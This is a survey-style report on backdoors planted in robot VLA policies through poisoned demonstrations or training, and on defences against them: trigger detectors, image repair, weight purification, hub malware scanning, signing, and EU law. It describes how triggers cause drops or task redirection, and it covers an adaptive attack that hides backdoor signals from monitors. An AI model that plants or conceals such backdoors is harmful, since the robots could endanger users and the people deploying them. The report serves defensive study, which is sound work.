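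Microsoft researchers published a scanner for language models in February 2026. It prompts an open-weight model to repeat pieces of its training data, which may include poisoned examples, and then checks whether any of those pieces affect the model's attention and output as a trigger would. The first step doesn't work on a policy that outputs only movements, because such a policy can't output the text of its training instructions.

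Downloaders can also compare a checkpoint with the official base model. If the publisher says fine-tuning left the vision-language part unchanged, those weights should match exactly, and a mismatch is a good reason to reject the file. A match narrows down where a backdoor could be, but it can't rule out poisoned demonstrations, because they affect the weights that fine-tuning was supposed to change.

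### Compressing and blurring the camera image

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance might try to destroy it in every image. JPEG compression and blurring remove fine detail, take little compute and require no knowledge of the attack.

Huang and colleagues tested image compression and blurring against their redirection attack on OpenVLA-OFT. Compression reduced completion of the attacker's task from 86.4% to 75.2%, and blurring reduced it to 72.6%. Normal task success also fell, from 95.2% to 92.4% with compression and 91.0% with blurring, so part of the apparent protection came from making the robot worse in general. The trigger was a whole object, and an object such as a cup is still recognisable when slightly blurred.

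In another test, Fu and colleagues compressed images much more heavily before giving them to policies backdoored with BadVLA or INFUSE, but the triggered robot still failed every task. The same happened when they added random noise. Compression might work better against a faint trigger, but the triggers in most of the robot studies are plainly visible.

### Finding the trigger and painting it out

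TrustVLA, the defence that Fu and colleagues developed, tries to remove only the trigger. It works on an unmodified policy, in three steps.

The first step is to detect that something is wrong. OpenVLA divides an image into 256 patches and represents each one as a token, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. At every layer, TrustVLA passes each token through the part of the model that normally scores possible outputs. It adds up the exponentials of the scores to get a total E, which the team calls evidence, and converts this into an uncertainty

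u = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the number of possible outputs. In a normal image, some patches have much more evidence than others, so their uncertainties differ. With a trigger in view, evidence rises across the image and the differences shrink. For example, patches with evidence of V and 3V have uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies both totals by ten, the uncertainties become 0.08 and 0.03, which are lower and much closer together.

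TrustVLA combines this effect with two other signs, an unusual build-up of evidence and an unusual spread of uncertainty in the first layer. It raises an alarm if the combined score exceeds a threshold set from clean runs.

The second step locates the cause. TrustVLA lists image patches that receive much more attention in the model's later layers than in the model as a whole. Ordinary objects can attract attention too, so TrustVLA temporarily masks small groups of these patches and recalculates the score. It accepts a group only if masking it returns the score to normal and the group covers no more than 16 patches, about 6% of the image.

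In the third step, TrustVLA fills in the accepted region to match its surroundings and gives the edited image to the policy. If no small region explains the alarm, the intended response is to stop.

TrustVLA reduced BadVLA's average attack success rate, which is the share of normal task success that the trigger removes, from 100% to 7.0%. The reduced rate ranged from 0.6% on LIBERO's Spatial suite to 9.5% on its Long suite. For INFUSE, the average with TrustVLA was 2.2%. TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack, and normal task success hardly changed.

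Testing regions by masking them was worth the extra work. In a smaller experiment with BadVLA, choosing the region by attention alone restored triggered task success to an average of 74.0%, compared with 88.4% for the full method. When Fu and colleagues gave the system the trigger's exact location, success reached 96.1%, compared with 90.2% in the main tests. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from editing the wrong area, and they were concentrated in cluttered scenes where the trigger was close to objects the robot needed.

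Speed is less of a problem, since monitoring clean runs added 6 to 21 milliseconds to a model call that took a little over 100. The defender also needs some trusted runs to set the threshold. In a test on stored data, a threshold set from five clean examples gave false alarms 17% of the time, and using 40 examples cut that to 2.5%.

The team also tried TrustVLA on a physical arm running a π0.5 policy backdoored with BadVLA. The trigger was a purple wooden block.

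| Task, 30 runs per condition | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put all the strawberries in a bowl | 17 | 1 | 15 |
| Place one block on a plate and stack another on it | 28 | 1 | 24 |

The recovery is impressive, although the robot still failed half of the strawberry runs, mostly because the backdoored policy was already poor at that task.

An attacker who knows about TrustVLA could train the backdoor to leave a weaker trace. Fu and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the attacker's loss to make triggered images produce the same internal signs as clean ones. TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered runs at each of two settings. This is encouraging, but it covers only one suite and one way of hiding the backdoor. The team does not claim that TrustVLA works against triggers in words, triggers that cannot be separated from useful objects,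 or more capable adaptive attackers.

### Rebuilding suspicious parts of the image

Bera, the defence introduced in *When Attention Betrays*, also edits the image, but identifies the trigger differently. The defender first collects tokens from successful clean runs and calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how their values vary together. For a new token b, the distance from normal is

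s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if clean tokens vary little in that direction. Separately, Bera sorts the tokens into six groups by how much attention they receive in the later layers, and selects the group with the most. Six is the number of joints in the robot's arm, though it's hard to see why that should determine how to group parts of an image. Bera treats tokens flagged by both tests as suspicious. A small decoder, fine-tuned on images from the robot's own tasks, then reconstructs the corresponding patches from the rest of the image.

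The team tested Bera on real robots with OpenVLA and another policy, DexGraspVLA. The robots had to grasp a drinks can, lift a cube, pull out a tissue and shake hands, with 30 trials per task. In the main tests, the trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view, meant to cause a dangerous movement such as hitting the table. Bera reduced the rate of these movements from 90–97% to 3–13%. Normal task success fell by no more than 3.3 percentage points.

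The robot sometimes avoided the dangerous movement but still failed to complete the task. With DexGraspVLA, it completed 74.2% of its tasks when the trigger was present and Bera was on. With the best competing method, which masked random parts of the image before reconstructing it, the robot completed 34.2%.

These conditions favoured the defence. The attacker had poisoned 30% of the data, and a checkerboard stands out in a kitchen or an office. The attack succeeded more often when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fitted the scene. Each demonstration also paired a single image, taken before the movement began, with the whole sequence of joint positions. If the policy worked the same way when deployed, Bera had to clean only one image per task, whereas with most VLA policies it would have to clean an image at every model call.

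### Learning what normal processing looks like

TMT raises an alarm when either of two scores shows that the policy is processing its inputs abnormally. It does not try to find or remove a trigger. The defender trains a separate network for each score on trigger-free runs of the suspect policy and leaves the policy unchanged.

The first score checks the tokens that enter the policy's main network. TMT learns their usual structure by flow matching, the method SmolVLA uses to generate actions. It mixes the tokens X with random noise ε and trains a network f to predict ε − X. When there is no noise in the mixture, the best prediction is −X, because the noise is independent of the tokens and averages zero. The score is therefore

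s = ‖X + f(X; c)‖² / (N·d)

where N is the number of tokens, d is the length of each one, and c is the average of the tokens from the previous model call. A high score means that the tokens don't fit the patterns in the normal runs.

For the second score, another network learns from normal runs to predict how the tokens change from each layer of the model to the next. During monitoring, TMT averages the largest prediction errors for one pair of neighbouring layers. This could expose a trigger that looks ordinary as input but causes unusual processing later in the model.

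TMT's networks learn only from trigger-free runs, but TMT needs a triggered run to choose which layers to use. The first score has to flag a suspicious run on a familiar task. TMT then selects the pair of layers where that run deviated most from normal, without needing a label that the run was malicious. TMT's results on unfamiliar tasks are therefore for a detector that has already processed one run in which the same backdoor was triggered.

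On unfamiliar tasks, the first score alone caught only 0.6% of runs with GoBA's trigger and 15.2% with DropVLA's, while the second score caught 83.4% and 73.6%.

### Detectors on attacks planted through data

*TMT* compares its own method with ten others on OpenVLA-OFT. The team trained each detector on normal runs from three tasks in LIBERO's Long suite and tested it on other tasks from that suite. This test is demanding because a new task also makes the robot's inputs and movements look unfamiliar.

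The table shows some of the methods. Each cell gives the percentage of triggered runs that the detector caught, followed by the percentage of normal runs that it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Original purpose | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | Backdoors in robot policies | 100 / 0.6 | 83.4 / 8.6 | 73.6 / 0 |
| TrustVLA | Backdoors in robot policies | 100 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 50.9 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
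| ReDiffuser | Confidence in planned actions | 100 / 4.0 | 15.1 / 0.3 | 22.8 / 0 |
| FIPER | Predicting robot failures | 0 / 1.7 | 5.1 / 1.1 | 26.0 / 0 |
| Random network distillation | Recognising unfamiliar inputs | 1.4 / 8.6 | 0.6 / 37.4 | 16.8 / 30.4 |
| STRIP | Backdoors in image classifiers | 22.6 / 0 | 4.0 / 0 | 0.8 / 2.0 |
| DUP-MS | Backdoors in language models | 0 / 0.3 | 4.9 / 0 | 1.6 / 2.0 |

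TrustVLA worked very well against BadVLA but was nearly useless against the other two attacks. With GoBA, it raised an alarm in 51% of normal runs and 18% of triggered ones, so an alarm made it more likely that the trigger was absent.

The likely reason is that BadVLA's extra loss term creates a large internal difference that a monitor can detect, and poisoned demonstrations can't add such a term. Fu and colleagues designed TrustVLA after studying BadVLA and INFUSE, both of which require control over the model's training. A detector tuned to such attacks can miss a backdoor planted through contributed data, so its score against BadVLA is a poor measure of the risk from a shared dataset.

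Other differences may also have contributed. The trigger in this version of DropVLA combined a word with a mark in the image, and TrustVLA isn't claimed to handle triggers in words. GoBA is a fairer test because its trigger is a visible object, but it makes the robot carry out a sensible-looking task, whereas BadVLA makes it flounder. Unfamiliar tasks explain only part of the poor result. When the detectors could learn from normal runs of every task, TrustVLA still caught only 18.6% of GoBA runs and raised false alarms in 22.2% of normal ones.

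TMT's lead calls for some caution too. Its team ran the comparison after the fact (the paper calls it "post-hoc") and may have made some choices after seeing earlier results. The team also adapted the rival methods itself. An independent test with settings fixed in advance would be more convincing.

TMT also performed well on other policies, but the ranking of the other methods did not hold. TMT caught 87.7% of GoBA runs with π0.5 and 83.3% with VLA-Adapter, with false alarms below 1% on both. FIPER, which caught almost nothing on OpenVLA-OFT, caught 86.7% on π0.5, though with 8% false alarms.

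Detection is much easier on familiar tasks. When normal runs of every task were available, TMT caught 95.4% of GoBA runs and all DropVLA runs, and FIPER also caught all the DropVLA runs. Even random network distillation, the simplest method in the table, caught 85.8% of GoBA runs with 3.4% false alarms. A developer whose robot repeats a few fixed tasks can record normal runs of each and may get useful protection from an old, simple detector.

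### False alarms, late alarms and a physical trial

Triggers should be rare in ordinary use, so even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that one run in 1,000 contains GoBA's trigger. At TMT's rates for unfamiliar tasks, the robot would have an 83% chance of catching that attack but would also raise about 86 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be genuine. An operator who had to investigate each one would probably soon stop taking them seriously.

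An alarm can also come too late. In the tests on unfamiliar tasks, TMT caught GoBA almost immediately on average, but its alarms for DropVLA came an average of 5.7 model calls after the trigger appeared. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the gripper opened within about 10 milliseconds, so the object could hit the floor well before the alarm. Stopping the robot then might prevent further damage, but not the drop. A monitor has more time to catch GoBA, because the robot has to approach, grasp and carry an object.

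The TMT team also ran a physical trial with GoBA, using a π0.5 policy on a WidowX arm. They trained the detectors on normal runs of two pick-and-place tasks and tested them on two others, with 30 runs per task. TMT caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms.

Random network distillation did exactly as well. This method trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is accurate on inputs like those in the training data and poor on others, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar input. In this comparison, the method used only the robot's own state, such as joint positions, and not the camera image.

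In the example shown, the robot should have put a carrot in a pot but instead picked up a knife and moved it to the middle of the workspace. If the arm never went to the knife in normal tasks, its joint positions alone would have been enough to reveal the attack. The same method caught only 0.6% of GoBA runs on unfamiliar simulated tasks, perhaps because normal movements there varied more. The physical trial shows that detection can work on a real arm, but it was too easy to show that TMT's extra complexity helps. The trial was also small. If each detector was tested on 60 normal runs, as the percentages suggest, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 5%.

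### Checking a critical action before it happens

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and check its commands. For example, the controller could let the gripper open only when independent measurements show that it is safe, such as when the object is resting on a surface or is just above its destination. The controller would apply this rule to every command, including each one in an action chunk, so the defender would not need to detect a trigger first.

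Such a gate should work well against DropVLA. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the object was typically about 15 centimetres above the table when the gripper released it. A rule that kept the gripper closed above two centimetres would have blocked those drops, regardless of the trigger or how the attacker had planted the backdoor.

The rule also needs exceptions, because a robot may have to drop an object into a deep basket, and a gripper that has closed on someone's fingers must be able to open at once. The height measurement should come from a separate sensor, because someone who can edit the policy's camera feed could also falsify a height measured from it.

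A gate that checks one action can't catch an attack in which each action is acceptable on its own. In GoBA, the robot picks up the wrong object and puts it down gently, so a gate would have to identify the held object and compare it with the instruction. That is close to checking the plan, as PROTEA does for robots with written plans. None of the defence studies discussed here tests a gripper gate against a backdoor, so the argument for using one is based on how the attacks work.

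### Repairing a model when the trigger is known

TMT's team also tried to repair backdoored policies through self-distillation, in which a copy of the policy (the student) learns from the original (the teacher). The teacher sees only scenes without the trigger, where it behaves properly. The defender carries out the teacher's actions in two matching simulated scenes, one with the trigger and one without, and the student learns to give the teacher's action in both.

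If o is the normal observation and õ is the matching one with the trigger, training minimises

‖student(o) − teacher(o)‖² + ‖student(õ) − teacher(o)‖²

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second breaks the link between the trigger and the malicious action. The backdoored model gives the right answers whenever the trigger is absent, so the defender doesn't need a clean model.

| Attack | Success before repair, without / with trigger | Success after repair, without / with trigger |
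|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% / 0% | 91.8% / 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% / 0.4% | 94.6% / 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% / 0% | 94.4% / 95.5% |

The results are excellent for attacks planted in such different ways, though the team calls them preliminary. The method needs examples that contain the trigger, so it is mainly useful after an incident.

The developer could recreate the scene of the incident in a simulator and train the student policy on versions with and without the suspicious object. This would be harder with a physical robot, because the same actions have to produce matching scenes. It's also unclear whether the repair works for other triggers. If an attacker planted two, training the policy to ignore one would give little reason to expect it to ignore the other.

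### Repairing weights without knowing the trigger

Fu and colleagues tested two repairs that do not require the trigger. One, Fine-Pruning, removes parts of the network that seem inactive on clean data, then trains the rest on clean examples. In their most complete test, on a policy with INFUSE's backdoor, the repaired robot failed all 500 runs without the trigger and all 500 with it, so the repair removed the threat only by ruining the policy.

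The other repair compares the suspect model with its clean base and resets the 20% of components that have changed most. It had almost no effect on BadVLA, leaving an average attack success rate of 99.9%. With INFUSE, the average fell to 60.1%, ranging from 20.9% on the Spatial suite to 98.9% on Goal. Components can also change a lot from learning the robot's task, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is malicious.

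A newer method examines the direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, studied models that answer questions about images or write captions for them. They took the difference between a layer's fine-tuned and original weights and compared its strongest directions with those from clean fine-tuning. Most were within 30 degrees of a clean direction, but in each of six attacks one was more than 70 degrees away, and removing it eliminated the backdoor.

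A defender usually has no clean fine-tuned model for comparison, so the method, OrthoPurify, makes a rough one by training the original weights on a few clean examples for as few as two steps. Early training is enough to show the main directions, even though the resulting model is far from finished. If the columns of D are the suspicious directions, the repaired weights are

W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

This subtracts only the part of the change that lies along those directions. Yang and colleagues report that the repair cut attack success to near zero on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL while preserving normal performance.

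*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes CleanSight, a method that intervenes while such a model is running. CleanSight measures how the model's attention is divided between the image and the text of the request. In the middle layers, a trigger makes the image's share unusually large. When CleanSight detects this, it makes the later layers ignore the image tokens with the most attention. Attack success fell to about 5% or less in every reported test, while blurring left it above 84%. Randomly removing 90% of the image tokens also left the backdoor almost fully effective, so CleanSight's success depended on which tokens it removed.

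No one appears to have tried OrthoPurify or CleanSight on a robot policy. Both could plausibly work, because VLA models contain similar vision-language parts and their base weights are often public. But they were tested on attacks that made a model produce one fixed phrase, and Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples. A robot redirected to another task has to produce different movements as the scene changes, and five poisoned demonstrations may leave a weaker trace than 1,500 poisoned images. The poor results for STRIP and DUP-MS on unfamiliar robot tasks are another reason not to assume that success with classifiers or language models will carry over to robots.

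OrthoPurify could wrongly remove a robot's legitimate skill as a backdoor, because fine-tuning for a new arm may teach many skills that a handful of clean examples doesn't cover. It also examines only ΔW, the change in weights since the base model's release. If the attacker tampered with the base model, as in INFUSE, the backdoor is already in the original weights, and subtracting part of ΔW doesn't remove it.

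## What model hubs and robotics platforms check

Hugging Face checks uploads mostly for malicious code. Its robotics library, LeRobot, mostly helps people record data in a usable form. One test of these checks is whether they would catch a single poisoned episode in a dataset the size of the one used in the DropVLA attack, which had 432 episodes. In the visual version of the attack, a poisoned episode differed from an ordinary one only by a dot on some of the images and some "open" commands where the gripper should have stayed closed.

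### Scanning files for malicious code

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation page describes the hub's basic check as of July 2026. The hub runs every file through a malware scanner each time someone saves a change to a model or dataset. If the scanner flags a file, the hub warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it.

The hub holds more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), so automated checks are hard to avoid. In that announcement, NVIDIA's chief executive said the company had agreed to buy the hub and would keep it open to every model builder. NVIDIA also develops the robot policy GR00T, so it would own both the main hub for robot policies and one of the policies on it.

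Several of the scans look for attacks that use pickle, the default format for model weights in the PyTorch software library. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which can call other functions on the computer. Loading a malicious file can therefore run an attacker's program before the policy produces any movement. The hub reads the instructions without running them, lists the functions they would import and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user.

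Outside companies supply further scanners. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file, because such code isn't always malicious. Protect AI's scanner, which the hub had added by December 2024, covers the pickle and Keras model formats. The open-source antivirus program ClamAV originally missed pickle attacks, but Cisco has since updated it to look for threats specific to AI models.

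Attackers have got past such scanners. In September 2025, the security company Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on the hub, and none of the scanners flagged it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) explains that the file could fetch a different model from the internet and load that instead. On a robot, the replacement could be a backdoored policy, even if the weights on the hub were sound.

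A safer format, safetensors, stores the weights as plain numbers with no instructions to run. When LeRobot splits training across several graphics cards, it gathers the finished policy into a single safetensors file, according to Hugging Face's announcement of the July release, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026). The format removes the risk of hidden code in the weights file, but it doesn't prevent backdoors, because a backdoor is made of ordinary weights. In the one-feature policy, the backdoor was the number −2, which is a valid weight.

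A malware scanner would also correctly pass the poisoned DropVLA episode, because the episode contains only images, text and numbers.

The hub's documentation also covers two-factor login, cryptographic signing of changes and scanning for secrets, such as passwords uploaded by mistake. These features make it harder to take over someone else's account, but they don't stop contributors from uploading poisoned data from their own. The hub also has moderation, but a moderator would need some reason to look at one episode among hundreds.

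### What LeRobot checks in a dataset

LeRobot's dataset format records the task description, the type of robot, the frame rate and the types of sensor, according to Cadene and colleagues. None of these fields shows who made a recording or whether anyone reviewed it. The format makes some mistakes easier to find, such as a missing camera. But a DropVLA episode has the right cameras, the right number of values at each step and an allowed gripper command, so it passes a format check.

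LeRobot 0.6.0 added tools that assess the content of an episode. One is Robometer, a model with about four billion parameters, trained on more than a million robot recordings. It takes a video and an instruction and scores how far the robot has progressed and whether it succeeded. TOPReward gives the same inputs to a general vision-language model and takes its score from the probability that the model's next word would be "True". Both tools can add a progress score for every frame to the dataset, and developers can use these scores to inspect the dataset's quality.

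These scores would probably expose some poisoned episodes. Bühler and Schutera's frozen videos show no progress, and in GoBA's recordings the robot visibly does the wrong task. But DropVLA's poisoned episodes reuse images from clean runs. The video shows a robot carrying a bowl to a plate, as instructed, so it should score about as well as the original. The attack changes the recorded gripper commands, which neither tool uses, and the 0.6.0 announcement describes no check comparing commands with the robot's movements.

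The same limitation applies to *RoboJev* (2026), a newer open model that judges success from camera images. The paper illustrates two SO-101 episodes, and the model gave the successful one a 99.5% probability of success and the failed one 2.2%. Its developers explicitly do not present it as a safety certification.

The scoring tools are also optional. The announcement describes no content check that an episode must pass before it reaches the hub. One new recording mode uploads episodes continuously while the robot works, which makes it easy to publish demonstrations that no one has watched. Bühler and Schutera point out that nothing in this arrangement guarantees that contributors are honest.

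For finished policies, LeRobot now includes LIBERO-plus, a benchmark with roughly 10,000 altered versions of LIBERO tasks. It varies conditions such as lighting, camera position and instruction wording to find out when a policy fails. It is much harder than ordinary LIBERO, but a backdoored policy could still pass if none of the changes resembled its trigger.

### What a signature proves

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a four-step method for signing AI models so that users can detect tampering.

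1. The publisher's computer calculates a hash of each file, hᵢ = H(fileᵢ). A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one number in the file changes.
2. It lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher should have.
4. The downloader's computer recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the matching public key.

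Publishers can lose or leak private keys, so OpenSSF's method also supports Sigstore, a free signing service that does not require a permanent key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. It then records the signature in a searchable public log. If the signature, certificate and log entry are valid, the downloader knows that someone in control of that account signed these exact files around the time the certificate was issued.

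A downloader can't tell from a valid signature how the policy behaves. If an honest developer unknowingly trains on the poisoned DropVLA episode and signs the result, the signature is still valid. The contributor can also validly sign the poisoned dataset. *Pickle Scanning* likewise notes that signed changes on the hub establish where a file came from but not that it is safe.

Signatures are much more useful when someone changes a file after its owner has signed it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a Microsoft technique called Lazarus, which plants a backdoor in an AI agent by editing fewer than ten neurons in the finished model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique requires no retraining. If an attacker edited a signed model this way and passed it on as the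 original, the hashes would no longer match. But an attacker who published the edited model under their own name could sign it again.

Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits. That is encouraging for detecting this kind of attack. It may not help much with poisoned demonstrations, because fine-tuning legitimately changes many weights and a backdoor learned at the same time leaves no separate edit to find.

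A signature is also only as trustworthy as the key or account behind it. The robot-security company VicOne describes a flaw that let attackers obtain encryption keys protecting a robot's firmware, its built-in software. With those keys, they could have made altered firmware that passed integrity checks and reached robots through the manufacturer's normal updates. VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks* therefore recommends also comparing a policy's weights with separately stored hashes. This is sensible, provided that the stored hashes came from a clean policy.

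### Bills of materials and model cards

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product, with their versions, licences and origins. SPDX and CycloneDX are two widely used formats. SPDX is being extended to describe datasets, models and the relationships between them, and CycloneDX has a machine learning version that treats a model as a component with its own origin and licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

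For a SmolVLA policy, such an inventory could list the base checkpoint, the LeRobot version and each fine-tuning dataset, with a hash for every item. If one of those datasets contained a poisoned episode, the inventory would still be accurate, but it would not reveal the poisoning.

A model card is a document written for people that usually covers what a model is for, how well it performs and what its limitations are. On Hugging Face, it begins with a structured header where the publisher can name the licence, the base model and the training datasets. The hub displays the licence label from this header. An honest developer whose policy has a DropVLA backdoor could accurately report that the policy completes about 98% of its normal tasks.

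These records are more useful after someone has found a problem. The table shows how each one could help if a dataset turned out to contain a single poisoned episode.

| Record | Contributor poisoned the episode before publishing | Someone altered the episode after publication | After the poisoning comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the dataset | Valid | Fails | Identifies the account that signed |
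| Signature on the policy | Valid | Valid, if training came after the change | Confirms which policy files are affected |
| Bill of materials with hashes | Lists the dataset as normal | Exposes the change, if someone compares the hashes | Helps find every policy trained on the dataset |
| Model card | Names the dataset at best | Names the dataset at best | Helps find the same policies, if the publisher filled it in |

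None of these records identifies the bad episode. That would require a history for each episode, which *RoboLineage* (2026) tries to provide. This research system tracks robot recordings through repeated rounds of collection and training. Language models review each recording for suitability, and the system stores their advice separately from the decision to accept the recording for training. If an accepted episode later proved to be poisoned, a developer could use this record to look up who or what had approved it. The language models might still miss DropVLA's altered commands if they relied on the video.

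### How often publishers name their data

A developer can use these records to trace a poisoned dataset only if publishers fill them in, and most don't. Jewitt and colleagues started with the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025, kept those with at least one "like", and added the base models they came from, for a total of 152,246. About 26% of these had a traceable dataset in their own header or in that of a model they were built on. The headers contained 12,514 different dataset names, and the team could not match almost a fifth of them to a dataset on the hub.

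The audit was mainly about licensing. Its licence figures cover 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models that had a permissive label, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, and were used in software on GitHub. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Among models trained on datasets with a complete licence and copyright notice, only 27.6% kept the notice.

This is mainly a legal problem, and a poisoned dataset can have all the correct licence documents. But a copyright notice names the data's owner, so losing it removes one way to trace a bad episode to its source. The loss also suggests that little information accompanies data on the hub. By comparison, 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the audit had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

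No audit appears to have counted robot policies and datasets separately. Their documentation could be better than the average model's, because many come from research groups that publish papers, or worse, because many come from hobbyists. The placeholder instructions Shukor and colleagues found in SmolVLA's community data suggest that at least some contributors write very little.

Outsiders can check much more of the training data for some of the best-known policies than for others. OpenVLA's robot demonstrations come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection pooled from many laboratories, and SmolVLA's come from public community datasets. Most of the robot data behind π0, the first of the π models, came from its developer's own robots and isn't public. NVIDIA trained GR00T on a mixture of robot recordings, human videos and synthetic data. Private data is harder for an outsider to poison,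 but users have to trust the developer's checks.

Public data can also be hard to trace. *RoboJev* gives the licences of many of its sources, but three of its datasets had no explicit licence in the copies its developers obtained. Some community sources had since changed, and the developers acknowledge that they can't fully document the origin of all the training data. They did record the exact version of the source snapshot for their illustrated episodes. If every developer did this for every dataset, later tampering would be much easier to rule out.

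*HABIT* (2026), a dataset for teaching robots to work around people, has fuller documentation. It comes with a file in Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, which covers the data's origin, limitations, biases and tested uses. A program could read that file before training and reject the dataset if the file didn't state its origin, but it couldn't check whether the publisher's statements were true.

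### Software flaws and attacks so far

Most of the security problems researchers have confirmed in open robotics are ordinary software flaws. The most serious one in LeRobot affected the feature that lets a robot send camera images to a policy on another computer. That computer accepted pickle data over the network without checking who had sent it, so anyone who could reach the computer could run commands on it. The robot's side had the same weakness. MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official record, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

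A researcher reported the problem in December 2025, and the LeRobot team acknowledged it the following month, according to The Hacker News (2026). Another researcher, Valentin Lobstein, found it independently and published details in April 2026, when it was still unpatched. Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, said the security of working robots had not been a strong focus because people had mainly used the library for research and prototypes. Lobstein noted the irony that Hugging Face had created safetensors because pickle is dangerous.

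The team planned to fix the flaw in version 0.6.0, but the announcement of that version doesn't mention the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version. That is consistent with a fix but doesn't confirm one, because its version range comes from the official record, which predates the release of 0.6.0. In April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had noted a working demonstration of the attack but no use of it by criminals.

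Complete robots have had similar problems. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* reported two ways to take full control of the robot, one of which starts over Bluetooth. No one had yet verified which firmware versions fixed the flaws.

An attacker who can take over the robot or the computer running its policy has little need to poison demonstrations. But a software update can fix a security flaw for everyone who installs it, while a backdoor stays in every copy of the weights until someone replaces or repairs them.

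The closest parallel to poisoned demonstrations comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a computer. *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make such agents run an attacker's code. The same two routes matter in robotics, where developers also fine-tune on other people's data and download other people's weights. The possible harm differs because a coding agent can steal a password, while a policy such as OpenVLA can only move an arm.

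Microsoft had not seen its other technique, Lazarus, in real attacks, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026).

### Why the lack of a known case is weak evidence

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of a backdoored robot policy outside research. VicOne describes a hypothetical case in which a yellow floor marker makes a mobile robot in a warehouse ignore obstacles. This scenario goes well beyond the experiments VicOne cites, since GoBA and BadVLA tested robot arms at tables. GoBA's 97% success rate came from a simulator, with 10% of the demonstrations poisoned.

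The lack of cases would be reassuring if someone would probably have noticed one. Suppose that k backdoored policies exist and that each has a probability d of being discovered and made public. The chance of hearing about none of them is

(1 − d)^k

If d is 1%, there is an 82% chance of hearing nothing about any of 20 such policies. With about 300 policies, that chance would fall below 5%, and hearing nothing would be surprising. No one knows the true value of d, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

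The hub's scanners don't look for this kind of backdoor, and the policy works normally until the trigger appears. The attacker may not have used the trigger yet. If they have, the owner sees the robot drop something or stop, which low-cost robots often do anyway. Bühler and Schutera's arm failed in about half its runs even without a trigger. To find the backdoor, an owner would have to suspect the training data, reproduce the failure and trace it to a dataset that the publisher may never have named.

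Attacks on ordinary software can be hard to notice too. In March 2026, attackers compromised several widely used programming tools, including the AI package LiteLLM, and stole login details from people who installed them. According to VicOne, the campaign was discovered only because a bug in the malware caused a crash. A poisoned policy contains no malware that could cause such a crash.

It's also quite possible that no one has tried. Most open policies run on inexpensive arms in homes and laboratories, where an attacker would gain nothing by making an arm drop a Lego brick, and someone who wants to cause harm has easier options. That could change as companies use more of these policies, and the current checks would probably miss the first attempts.

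## What security standards and laws require

Hugging Face decides what to check, and LeRobot's scoring tools are optional, so any duty to look for poisoned demonstrations would have to come from the law. Suppose a small firm downloads an open policy, fine-tunes it on community recordings, installs it on a robot arm and sells the robot in the European Union under its own name. One of the recordings, supplied by an attacker, causes the robot to drop whatever it is holding when a certain sticker comes into view. Under EU law the firm is responsible for almost all of the consequences, but no EU rule now in force specifically requires it to look for a backdoor before the sale.

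Three EU laws matter most here. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, the Machinery Regulation covers physical safety, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the cybersecurity of products that contain software. Their main requirements take effect on different dates, some of which legislators have already changed.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
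| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for regulated products, and matching rules for machinery |

### When the AI Act's rule on poisoning applies

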